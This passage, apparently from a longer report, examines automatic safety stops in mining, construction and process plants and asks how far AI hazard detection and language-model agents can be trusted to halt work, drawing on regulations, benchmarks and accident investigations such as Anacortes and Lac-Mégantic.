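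A different type of sensor would fail more independently of the camera than a second camera would. Workers could wear electronic tags that a receiver on the excavator detects. Dust and darkness would not hide a tag, and the camera might still see someone who wasn't wearing one. The contractor would then have to choose a voting rule. If either sensor could stop the excavator, Ye's formula for unlike sensors would add their false trip rates, so the camera's false stops would continue however reliable the tags were. If both sensors had to detect a worker before the excavator stopped, a worker without a tag would have no protection.

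### Methane monitors

American coal mines must use two kinds of automatic stop that rely on simple sensors. One responds to methane, which seeps out of coal and can explode when it makes up about 5% of the air. Current federal regulations in the eCFR require mines to fit methane monitors to the machines that cut and load coal, with the sensor as close to the working face as practicable. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, has studied monitors that measure the heat from methane burning on a catalyst and others that measure how much infrared light the gas absorbs.

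At 1.0% methane, the monitor must give a warning that is visible to someone who can switch off the machine. At 2.0%, it must automatically cut the machine's power or, on a diesel machine, shut down the engine. It must do the same if it malfunctions. A trained person must calibrate it with a known mixture of air and methane at least every 31 days, and the mine must keep the records for a year.

The monitor warns at 1.0% and halts the machine at 2.0%, well before the gas can explode. Regulators set these limits in advance, so miners do not have to argue underground about how much gas is too much. Under the rule, the monitor cuts power only to the machine that carries it, not to the whole mine.

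For certain metal and nonmetal mines, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's rule *Methane monitors (V-A mines)* also requires the monitor to keep anyone from restarting the equipment while methane is at the shutdown level. Approved monitoring equipment may stay on during the stop, which lets miners see whether the gas has cleared.

### Machines that stop for people

The other automatic stop deals with nearly the same danger as the excavator camera. A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum and passes it back along a conveyor that swings from side to side. The operator often controls it remotely from a few feet away in a narrow, poorly lit tunnel. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) found that proximity detection could have prevented 34 deaths between 1984 and 2013 in which these machines pinned,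 crushed or struck miners. It estimated that the systems could also have prevented about 238 injuries. Training and outreach had helped, but the deaths continued.

The 2015 rule requires most of these machines to stop before they touch a miner. By then, 425 of the 863 machines had a detection system, and mines had until March 2018 to equip the rest. MSHA (2015) projected that the rule would prevent nine deaths and 49 injuries over ten years.

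MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an accident report, explains how one of these systems works. Generators on the machine create electromagnetic fields around it. Each miner wears a device that measures the fields and sends radio signals, which the system uses to locate the miner. When the miner is in the warning zone, yellow lights flash on the machine and the device beeps slowly. If the miner gets closer, the lights turn red, the beeping speeds up, and the system disables the machine's travel and conveyor swing.

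MSHA first proposed that the system stop the machine at least three feet from a miner. Mining companies and others objected that slopes, slippery floors and imprecise signals made a fixed distance unworkable. NIOSH warned that the requirement could also hold back smarter systems that block only unsafe movements and so cause fewer nuisance stops. The final rule sets no distance and requires the system to stop only the machine's travel and the swing of its conveyor, because those movements cause the accidents and shutting down the whole machine would add wear without protecting anyone further.

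MSHA also dropped a proposal to protect the operator in the same way while the machine cuts coal. All 34 deaths had occurred while the machine was travelling or repositioning. During cutting, a stop zone could make the operator stand farther from the slow-moving machine and in the path of the vehicles that haul the coal.

Under the rule, the machine must not move if a part of the system mounted on it fails. But if the machine is in an unsafe place, such as under unsupported roof, miners may move it to where they can repair it, as long as the system gives a warning signal throughout.

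Mines must check the equipment every shift, which is appropriate because it may have to act many times a day. MSHA suggests testing it by hanging a miner's device from the roof, driving the machine towards it and seeing whether the machine would have hit a person wearing it.

The machine must stay still while any miner is in the stop zone, and it can move again once everyone has left. The same measurement starts and ends the stop, so nobody has to authorise the restart, and a person can't end the stop by insisting that there is no danger. Lifting a human stop-work order usually requires someone to judge whether the hazard has gone.

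The systems detect a device rather than the miner. All four that MSHA had approved by 2015 relied on a device the miner wears, so they cannot protect a miner who is not wearing it. The operator who died in March 2026 had defeated the system. When investigators later drove the machine towards his device, the system stopped it every time.

The evidence for their reliability is also weaker than operators of a chemical plant would expect. Every system needs MSHA approval, but that approval is meant to ensure that the system will not ignite gas, not that it will prevent crushing. NIOSH's *Mining and Machinery Struck-by Injuries* warns that mining equipment with programmable electronics can meet such electrical requirements and still be unsafe in operation. One commenter on the proposed rule said that no system had proved reliable enough in a coal mine to serve as a safety device. MSHA disagreed,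 based on its own tests and demonstrations. The rule requires a particular result and frequent checks but sets no maximum probability of failure.

### When a stop needs nobody's approval

Employers and regulators can accept these automatic stops partly because an instrument can measure each trigger. The people affected can dispute the threshold before anyone is in danger, as mining companies did with the three-foot rule, and afterwards the device only has to compare a reading with a number. An excavator camera can also have a threshold, such as stopping when its software reports 80% confidence that a person is in view. But that percentage is the model's estimate of its own accuracy and may be wrong in the situations where the model performs badly, which makes it a much less reliable basis for a stop than a methane reading.

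Designers also have to know in advance which state is safe. A closed valve keeps the high pressure away from the weaker pipe, and a machine without power cannot spark in a cloud of gas. If stopping could be dangerous, designers have to say so beforehand, as MSHA did for machines under unsupported roof. Stopping an excavator that is reversing on level ground is nearly always safe. Some processes are more dangerous when they stop partway through, and for those a fast and reliable trigger would not be enough.

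Somebody also has to test how often the device fails in conditions close to a real emergency. This is easy for a methane monitor, because a technician can expose it to a known gas mixture, and any two samples of that mixture are alike. It is harder for a camera that has to detect people, who vary far more. They kneel, carry plywood and stand half hidden behind skips, so a camera that passes a test with one upright volunteer may still miss the next person. A useful test would need many people, postures and lighting conditions, and the contractor would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

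Finally, an automatic stop has to be narrow in scope. The stop MSHA requires affects only two movements of one machine, and a false stop usually lasts only until a miner steps back. The stop zone can therefore be set generously, which causes some false stops but misses fewer hazards. If the same sensor halted the whole mine, each false reading would disrupt far more work, and managers would have a strong reason to make the system less sensitive.

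An interlock that cuts an excavator's drive while someone is behind it has a narrow scope and, on level ground, a known safe state. It is weaker than a methane monitor in its trigger and its tested failure rate, and how much weaker depends on how reliably the software recognises a person on a real building site.

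## How well can AI recognise a hazard on a working site?

The AI system ConstructAI monitors more than 40 construction sites in China for safety violations. It analyses video from fixed cameras, drones and cameras on workers' helmets. When it detects a violation, such as someone working at height without a harness, it alerts the worker within ten seconds, assigns the case to a manager and tracks it until someone corrects the problem. It has no power to halt the work.

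*ConstructAI*, a paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, compares results from before and after they installed the system.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations recorded | 929 | 1,200 |
| Violations corrected | 21 | 910 |
| Average delay before correction | About 340 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Hours spent on inspection per year | About 12,000 | About 4,800 |
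| Incidents per 1,000 worker-hours | 5.7 | 3.7 |

Recorded violations rose by 29%, while corrected violations rose more than fortyfold. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from following up on violations rather than finding more of them. An employer could get some of that benefit by making a named manager responsible for each problem, whoever spots it.

The fall in incidents is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison group, so other changes on the sites could explain the fall. At 5.7 incidents per 1,000 hours, a full-time worker would have about 11 a year, so the count must include events much milder than what most people would call an accident. The paper is also inconsistent about the 929 violations, describing them in one place as recorded by ConstructAI and in another as the total before its installation. One author works for a company where the team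 ran a case study. A stronger trial would compare similar sites with and without the system and count injuries from medical or insurance records.

The paper's accuracy test measures how closely the software can outline a person or object in a video from a written description, and the best version scored 55.6 out of 100. The paper doesn't report what share of real hazards the system catches or what share of safe scenes it flags.

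Zhang and colleagues report that the large AI models in the deployment became useful only once the team had added small ones that could run on site. They also report that clients cared at least as much about inspection hours, costs and downtime as about accuracy. That may not hold for a system that stops work, because each false alarm would add to the downtime.

### Three kinds of system

ConstructAI combines small object detectors, which run on site and look for a few dangerous actions, with a larger model in the cloud that interprets whole scenes. A third kind of software, used in process plants, reads instruments instead of images.

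An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score. The detector in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (Adil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has 11 labels, one for workers and ten for types of heavy machine. Labels alone do not identify a hazard, because a worker and an excavator can share a site safely. Engineers therefore add a rule, such as a minimum distance between the two, and adjust it for the position of the camera.

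An object detector can identify only the kinds of things it was trained to label. It has no label for ground that is about to give way under a crane, or for pressure trapped in a sealed pipe. It would draw the same box around a welder whether or not the welder had a permit.

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture in ordinary words, such as whether anyone is standing inside the excavator's swing zone. Nobody has to program a separate rule for each hazard, so in principle it can also flag a missing guardrail or a crack in a trench wall. But because a picture shows only surfaces, the model could not judge the strength of the soil behind the trench wall. It would also need access to the site's records to know whether a permit existed.

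Software that reads process data has nearly the opposite strengths. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a statistical monitor that tracks 42 signals from a simulated chemical plant, including temperatures, pressures and controller settings. The monitor learned from 3,040 samples of normal operation how these signals usually vary together. It then calculates how far the plant has moved from its usual state and how far the signals have departed from their usual relationships, and either measure can trigger an alarm. About one normal reading in 100 would cross a threshold of the kind the paper uses, so the monitor waits for three crossings in a row before raising an alarm.

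In four test runs, neither of the monitor's two numbers crossed its threshold before the fault began. The monitor confirmed a failed pump after 2 minutes, a loss of cooling after 1.5 minutes and a faulty pressure sensor after 1 minute. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a valve was gradually losing capacity. A separate program then suggested likely causes. Across 20 fault scenarios, a simple rule-based version ranked a true cause first in 14, and the language model GPT-5 mini did so in 18.

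AI can detect trapped pressure if the affected section of pipe has a gauge, but it cannot detect a fitter with an arm inside the machine, because no instrument measures that.

### Scores on test images

Two numbers describe how well a system recognises hazards. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe scenes it flags. Neither means much alone, since a system that flagged every image would have perfect sensitivity.

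Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested a case very close to the excavator example. Zhou edited photographs to create 355 pairs of scenes, each with the same worker and excavator. The worker stood inside the machine's operating zone in one picture and clear of it in the other. Two small, freely available vision-language models had to label each picture as hazardous or safe. Zhou also gave one of them 140 unedited photographs, each containing a worker and an excavator, half of which showed a violation of an operating-radius rule.

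The table combines Zhou's results with those in *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reports on one safety rule from ConstructionSite-10K, a collection of about 10,000 labelled site photographs. For that rule, the table shows the share of alarms that were false, not the false-alarm rate.

| Images | Model | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were false |
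|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited excavator scenes | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47% |
| Edited excavator scenes | InternVL3.5 8B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unedited excavator photographs | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.9% | 88.6% | 49% |
| ConstructionSite-10K, one rule | Molmo 7B, one wording of the question | 48.0% | – | 14% |
| ConstructionSite-10K, one rule | Molmo 7B, majority vote over ten wordings | 79.6% | – | 42% |
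| ConstructionSite-10K, one rule | Qwen2-VL 2B | 67.3% | – | 34% |
| ConstructionSite-10K, one rule | A GPT model | 76.4% | – | 80% |

On the unedited photographs, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but also 62 of the 70 safe scenes. If it could cut the excavator's drive, it would do so nearly every time a worker and the machine appeared in the same picture. Half of the photographs showed violations, so only about half of its alarms were false. On a site where violations are rare, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

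Molmo's errors depend heavily on how it is used. For every 100 real violations, asking the question once would find 48 and raise about 8 false alarms. Asking it in ten different wordings and taking the majority answer would find about 80 but raise about 57 false alarms. Neither method comes close to eliminating both missed violations and false alarms.

### A worker anywhere near an excavator

Zhou wanted to know why the models raised so many false alarms. The models might have failed to recognise the worker or the machine, failed to detect the distance between them, or detected it but given it too little weight.

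Zhou trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, the numbers they compute between receiving a picture and giving an answer. For Qwen, these classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a worker or an excavator was present. Given a near scene and a far one, they would rank the near scene as nearer about 82% of the time with Qwen and 91% with InternVL, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore contained information about distance, though their answers made little use of it.

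Zhou describes the decision with a simple equation:

score = b + Δr

Here r is 1 if the worker is in the operating zone and 0 if not. The constant b is the average score of a safe scene with a distant worker, and Δ is the amount added when the worker enters the zone. The model answers "hazard" if the score is above zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so the average safe scene already scored above zero. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was only 1.03, which is why it never classified a scene as safe.

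Qwen's high starting score came mostly from the worker's presence. When Zhou erased the worker from the same scenes, Qwen classified only 11% of them as hazardous. Adding a worker far from the machine raised the score by 1.48, more than twice as much as moving the worker into danger did. Qwen classified two out of three of even the most distant workers as at risk. The model had probably learned from its training data that pictures of workers beside excavators tend to be about danger.

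Raising the threshold above zero would reduce false alarms but miss more workers in danger. With the threshold set to catch 77.5% of them, Qwen would still flag about 64% of safe scenes. Zhou's best correction used the internal distance signal to lower the scores of scenes that appeared safe, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 42% at the same sensitivity. That would still be too high for an automatic stop, and more than one in five endangered workers would go undetected. The distance signal also did little better than guessing on the unedited photographs.

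Adil and colleagues got better results by first running an object detector, then writing the positions of the workers and machines into the question for a small vision-language model. The best of the six models tested improved from 34.5% to 50.6% on F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector added only 2.5 milliseconds per image. For a hazard that depends on distance, engineers would probably do better still to measure the distance and apply a fixed rule, as the older systems do. They could then keep the vision-language model for hazards that no simple rule describes.

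### Larger models

These were mostly small models. Adil and colleagues explain that large models need too much computing power to analyse several cameras on site in near real time, and that sending pictures to a commercial service raises privacy and security concerns. A supervisor who only wants a daily inspection could use a larger model, because a delay would matter less.

*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on photographs that inspectors took at more than 50 construction locations in China between July and November 2025. In one task, models had to choose the main hazard from four similar options, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 55.8% correct. In the other, they had to describe the hazard or confirm that there was none. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus was the best at judging whether a hazard was present, and was correct in 79.9% of cases. The best overall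 score was 60.7 out of 100, from Kimi K2.5.

These scores may understate what AI can now do on an ordinary site. Stronger models have appeared since, and Cui and colleagues selected pictures that had confused a small model. Some of the answers used for scoring may also be wrong, since the researchers kept the original answer in only 78% of the 60 difficult cases they rechecked.

The errors also varied with model size. Kimi K2.5 failed badly on 304 of 1,114 descriptions, and about 31% of those failures were false alarms in safe scenes. In most of the others, it described a plausible hazard that was not the real one. Qwen3-VL 4B, a much smaller model, had 495 failures, 71% of which were missed hazards. If this pattern holds more widely, a company that upgrades to a larger model could find more hazards but also get more false alarms.

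### Errors that come together

A learned detector, unlike a pressure sensor, can miss a worker even when none of its parts has failed. Whether it does depends on the light, the worker's posture and the background, so its tested error rate is only an average over the test images.

Suppose the excavator camera misses 1% of workers in daylight and 20% at dusk. If 95% of the supplier's test pictures show daylight and the rest show dusk, the measured miss rate is just under 2%. A crew that does half its work at dusk would face a rate of about 10.5%, more than five times the supplier's figure, with most of the misses at the end of the day.

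Misses also cluster in time. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same light, so whatever made a camera miss them in one frame will usually still be there in the next, and the camera may miss them for as long as they stay where they are. If misses were independent, a camera that checked ten frames a second and missed a person in one frame in ten would have a one in ten billion chance of missing them in all ten.

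In tests on real sites, accuracy also varies with conditions. In the study by Cui and colleagues, a model's accuracy typically differed by 8 to 13 percentage points between its best and worst months. GPT-4o ranged from 27.3% to 40.0%. One month had only 66 questions, so part of this variation is chance, but it persisted when the researchers looked only at hazard categories that were common throughout. Detectors for helmets and other protective equipment become less accurate when the light changes, workers stand close together or something blocks the view, according to *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026). *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) identifies differences between sites, and the cost of retraining for each one, as a main barrier to using such detectors.

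A contractor could reduce the problem by testing the camera on its own site and recording results separately for each condition it expects, such as day, dusk, rain and dust. If the camera did badly at dusk, the contractor could rely on another safeguard, such as electronic tags, after a certain hour.

### Machines that already stop

Manufacturers already sell excavators that stop for people. Komatsu (2020) introduced a detection system as standard equipment on an excavator in Japan. If its cameras detect a person, the system prevents the excavator from starting to travel or swing, and stops it if it is already travelling slowly. Caterpillar sells a system that warns the operator of a reversing machine, prevents movement and brakes automatically. A Kobelco excavator first sounds a warning in the cab, then interrupts its own operation if the danger continues, according to messe.tv's *Kobelco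 excavator with AI safety system*.

Each of these stops affects a single machine, and the Komatsu and Caterpillar systems act only on particular movements. A buyer would need to find out how a stop ends before relying on the system. If the machine can move again as soon as the person leaves the camera's view, a worker who crouches behind a pile of soil might end the stop by accident. If the operator can cancel the stop, the operator decides whether the machine stays stopped.

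Komatsu has added a more limited factory-fitted option to its European excavators, developed with the British company Safety Shield Global, that alerts the operator when a person enters a risk zone. HeavyQuip Magazine's *Komatsu Partners with Safety Shield Global to Bring Factory-Fit Human Detection* (2026) describes its accuracy as "industry-leading", a promotional phrase that doesn't indicate how often the system misses a person. The evidence for all four of these products comes from their manufacturers or trade coverage, and includes no independent measurements of misses, false stops or injuries.

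In some coal mines, a row of powered supports holds up the roof and moves forward as the coal is cut. Mining Journal, in a text supplied by the manufacturer, gives a more complete description of a stop, for a system that locates each operator by radio tag instead of camera. If an operator is too close to an advancing support, the system stops that support and sets it against the roof. The mine chooses the size of the stop zone, and operators can pause and restart the automatic sequence to pass a dangerous area safely.

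### Language models in a simulated plant

The agents in OperAItor can take more kinds of action than an excavator camera, although they work only in simulation. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, six of which shut the whole plant down. When something fails, the agents, which are built on language models, diagnose the fault and act as a human operator might, for example by starting a spare pump or reducing the flow of raw material. The aim is to fix the problem before an interlock stops the plant.

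The agents cannot bypass the interlocks or change their limits. Once an interlock acts, its commands stay in force until the reading returns to a safe range and someone requests a reset. In the tests, a simulated shift operator was responsible for requesting resets.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, 18 ended in a shutdown. They then tried four language models with five ways of checking a proposed action before carrying it out. The weakest allowed any action that the plant's controls would accept. In the second, the same language model reviewed its own proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth applied fixed rules, which required the agent to cite evidence from the plant's records, follow the written procedure and stay within its authority. The fifth combined the rules with a simulation.

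The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a shutdown. In the first column of results, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault continued. In the others, it acted only at certain events, such as a new serious alarm.

| Check on each action | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
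| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every arrangement had fewer shutdowns than the plant without agents. Fixed rules helped the weakest model most, cutting its shutdowns from 13 to 7. Reviews by the same model did not consistently help, and in two of the five columns they coincided with more shutdowns. This is probably because the reviewer missed the same problems as the agent it was checking, much as three cameras running the same software would miss the same worker. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance.

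Some actions made things worse. When a tank was leaking, an unchecked agent lowered the target for its liquid level, which drew out more liquid. The plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes without an agent. In another scenario, an agent's repeated adjustments upset the plant's balance so badly that it shut down after the original fault had gone.

The simulation also made the task easier by stopping its clock while the agents were deciding. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. After one kind of pump failure, the plant would shut down in about 7 minutes, so the slowest combination would have been too late. An interlock compares one reading with one limit, so it needs no such pause.

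In the four scenarios where the plant lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept it within safe limits. The right response was to hand the problem over. The interlocks were there to stop the plant if nobody solved it in time, so the agents could make mistakes without removing the last protection. An agent with the power to stop the plant could work under the same arrangement, adding its own stops while the interlocks stayed independent of it.

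### What the standards allow

International safety standards offer little help to an employer who wants AI to do the interlock's job. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, states that established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The report describes risks and methods but provides no way to certify a product. It warns that training may overemphasise common situations at the expense of rare but critical ones, and that a model which keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

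In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a panel tested a park-cleaning robot. The robot stopped at once when someone pressed its emergency button. Its camera detected most obstacles but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Because the camera was not safety-rated, the panel treated the robot's collision avoidance as useful but uncertified.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is needed because existing standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The first part will set out requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, on April 11, 2026.

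The 2024 report also sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make the system's decisions automatically. At level A2, it is part of the system but makes no such decisions, for example when it only helps diagnose faults. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI is isolated and has no effect on the safety function.

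If the excavator camera is the only thing that cuts the drive when someone walks behind the machine, it belongs at level A1, where missing a person is a failure of the safety system itself. The contractor could instead make electronic tags the safety function and use the camera to trigger extra stops. The ISO/IEC report places AI at level C if it clearly adds protection and its failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The camera could qualify if the tags alone kept the risk acceptable, and the contractor would then not have to prove its failure rate, which nobody yet knows how to do.

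## Can stopping the work make things more dangerous?

Using the camera to trigger extra stops makes sense only if the stops do no harm. Stopping an excavator that is reversing on level ground almost never causes harm. But crews also use excavators for lifting. If the software cuts all power while a length of pipe hangs over a trench, the people in the trench are left under a load that the operator may be unable to lower.

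Stopping a machine or process does not always put it in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it without danger. Wet concrete keeps pressing against its formwork and hardening after the crew stops, so halting halfway through a slab can leave a weak joint where the engineer didn't plan one. An open trench can collapse or injure a passerby, which is why the water crews in Havinga's study were reluctant to leave one.

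### Two ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories. According to *Stop Categories*, from the robot maker Universal Robots' manual, a category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping a machine when there is danger.

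A category 0 stop depends least on the machine's controls still working. But when it cuts power to a robot arm, each joint may brake as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to *Glossaries*, from another robot manual on ManualsLib. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path. The arm could therefore hit someone in a category 0 stop whom it would have missed in a category 1 stop.

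Escalators have a similar pair of stops. Perez describes a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which gently stops the steps within 60 inches. The emergency button stops them at once and can injure riders. That risk is worth taking when someone's clothing is caught in the steps, but not when the escalator needs cleaning.

Cutting power to a machine can put people in danger. A scrapyard excavator with a lifting magnet drops its load when the magnet loses power, unless the magnet has a backup supply. A category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the whole machine, could drop a steel beam on the person the camera had just detected. The contractor has to choose which functions the camera may cut, as MSHA did when it required mining machines to stop only their travel and conveyor swing.

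### Halfway through a chemical process

Chemical plants are harder to stop because the material inside them stays hot, pressurised or reactive after the equipment has halted. Perez explains that operators have to shut a process down in a set order, because cutting power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release they wanted to prevent. Under American law, even when a federal court clears a workplace because of imminent danger, the order may not exclude the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner". *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety, distinguishes emergency shutdowns that end with the plant at rest from those that end in "a different, safe state".

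The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* describes what happened when a refinery stopped at an arbitrary moment. On November 24, 1998, a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. One unit filled tall drums with hot, tarry oil, which operators then cooled into solid coke with steam and water. The power failed when one drum had been filling for about an hour and was 7% full. Steam did not return for about 12 hours, and by then the oil in the inlet pipe had begun to solidify, blocking the usual route for cooling.

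The refinery had no written procedure for a part-filled drum. After a similar interruption in 1996, water, oil and coke had poured out when workers opened the drum. An internal team had recommended writing a procedure, but nobody finished it. This time the supervisor let the drum stand overnight without water. The next morning its lower flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. The crew decided they could open it after injecting some steam. But only the material near the walls had cooled, and the core would have needed weeks to cool. When they opened the drum, about 37 hours after the power cut, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

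If an AI system had halted the unit at the same moment, it would have left the same part-filled drum. It might not have detected the danger afterwards either, because it would have received the same misleading temperatures, and a model trained on normal operation would have been trained on few examples of drums in that condition. To stop the unit safely, it would have needed data on how full the drum was and whether a procedure existed for emptying it.

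A process can also become dangerous long after it stops. In 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a chemical still inside. Steam leaking through closed valves heated the chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* advises companies to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby. Software could do this without any power to stop work, if the sensors were in the right places.

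### How dangerous are shutdowns and restarts?

People discussing these risks often cite the statistic that process accidents are five times more frequent during start-up than during normal operation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took it from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which cited a 1992 insurance survey of large property losses. The Center's parent body, AIChE, repeated it in *Be Smart* (2020), a guide to restarting plants after the pandemic.

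The other concerns "transient" operations, which include start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies. According to Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in them, yet they account for more than half of its process safety incidents. That would make an hour of transient operation at least nine times as likely to have an incident as any other hour. But LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* traces the figure to a 1998 study of 500 incidents collected in 1996. Counting emergencies as transient operations also inflates the comparison, because something has already gone wrong in an emergency.

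Both figures therefore rest on data about three decades old, and the first covers only start-ups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005) found that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 occurred during the start-up of continuous process equipment, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Some of the other 35 happened during other kinds of start-up. Better numbers may not exist, since an expert interviewed in *Chemical Processing*'s "What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations" knew of nobody who collects general statistics on shutdowns or start-ups.

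It is uncertain how much more dangerous start-up is than normal operation, but the extra danger is plausible because start-up requires many simultaneous steps and operators run many normally automatic systems by hand. A false stop at a continuous plant therefore puts a safely running process through a shutdown and a restart. Restarting an excavator after a false stop carries no comparable risk.

### Lac-Mégantic

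Stopping a machine can also remove a protection that nobody at the scene realizes it provides. On the night of July 5, 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer set the hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, shut down four of the locomotives and left the first one running to supply air to the train's brakes.

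Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, and the engineer had to test them. But he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were sufficient, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*.

At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the running locomotive. Firefighters used its emergency switch to cut off the fuel, which put out the fire, and turned off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed railway instructions. The company could not reach an employee with the right mechanical experience, so it sent a track foreman. The foreman discussed the train's condition by phone with the traffic controller, a qualified locomotive engineer who had secured trains at Nantes, and then left, as did the firefighters.

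With no locomotive running, the air slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The shutdown was only one of 18 contributing factors in the investigators' final report, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014). Properly set hand brakes would have held the train, and leaving a burning locomotive running would also have been dangerous. An AI system monitoring for smoke would have had good reason to shut the engine down. To do so safely, it would also have had to account for the engine's role in holding the train and make sure something else could hold it. There was time for that, because the train did not move until about 80 minutes after the fire call.

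Regulators responded with rules for leaving a stopped train. According to Perez, Transport Canada ordered railways to secure the cabs of unattended locomotives and barred them from leaving a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track.

### The passenger alarm

Railways have also had to decide how much effect a stop request should have when the person making it cannot see the whole situation. A passenger who notices smoke may not know that the train is about to enter a tunnel, where escape would be harder.

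Under BSI's *Railway applications*, a standard for main-line trains, the alarm automatically stops a train at a platform. Elsewhere, it alerts the driver, who can keep going or stop at a safe place. If the driver does not acknowledge the alarm, the train stops automatically.

American Public Transportation Association's *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (2024) sets out a similar design for new American trains:

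- While any car is still at the platform, the alarm triggers the emergency brake.
- Once the train has cleared the platform, the driver has a fixed time to acknowledge the alarm.
- If the driver does not, the train begins a full but reversible brake application. The driver can regain control by acknowledging the alarm and choosing another brake setting.
- The railroad must document in advance where and when the driver should not brake. Possible examples include tunnels, bridges, high embankments, fire and flooding.

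Between stations, this design works as a delayed provisional stop, which takes effect unless a person with better information intervenes. The train therefore stops even if the driver isn't paying attention. American railroads need a federal waiver to use the design because existing rules require an emergency brake that acts directly.

The standard also requires a signal that tells the passenger the request has gone through. London Underground passengers at Holland Park station had no such reassurance in 2013, when a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. According to Perez, they pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers left a train on their own in similar circumstances. If people can't tell whether anyone has received their warning, they may do something more dangerous than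 waiting.

The excavator could use both parts of this design. If someone steps behind it while it is reversing, the camera should stop its travel at once, as the alarm does at a platform. If someone walks under a suspended pipe, the software could sound an alarm, block any movement towards that person and give the operator a few seconds to respond. The operator could then move the load away and lower it. If the operator did not respond, the machine would come to a controlled stop and hold the load in place. The contractor would have to confirm beforehand that the machine could do this safely.

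### What an AI system would need to know

A worker who calls a stop does not need to know how to shut the job down. On an offshore rig, for example, the person in charge of the job handles the shutdown. An AI system could likewise detect the danger and leave a person to carry out the stop. It needs to know more if it acts on the equipment directly, and more still if the stop is wider in scope.

| Scope | Example of a safe state | What the system must know about the current stage | Response if an immediate halt is unsafe |
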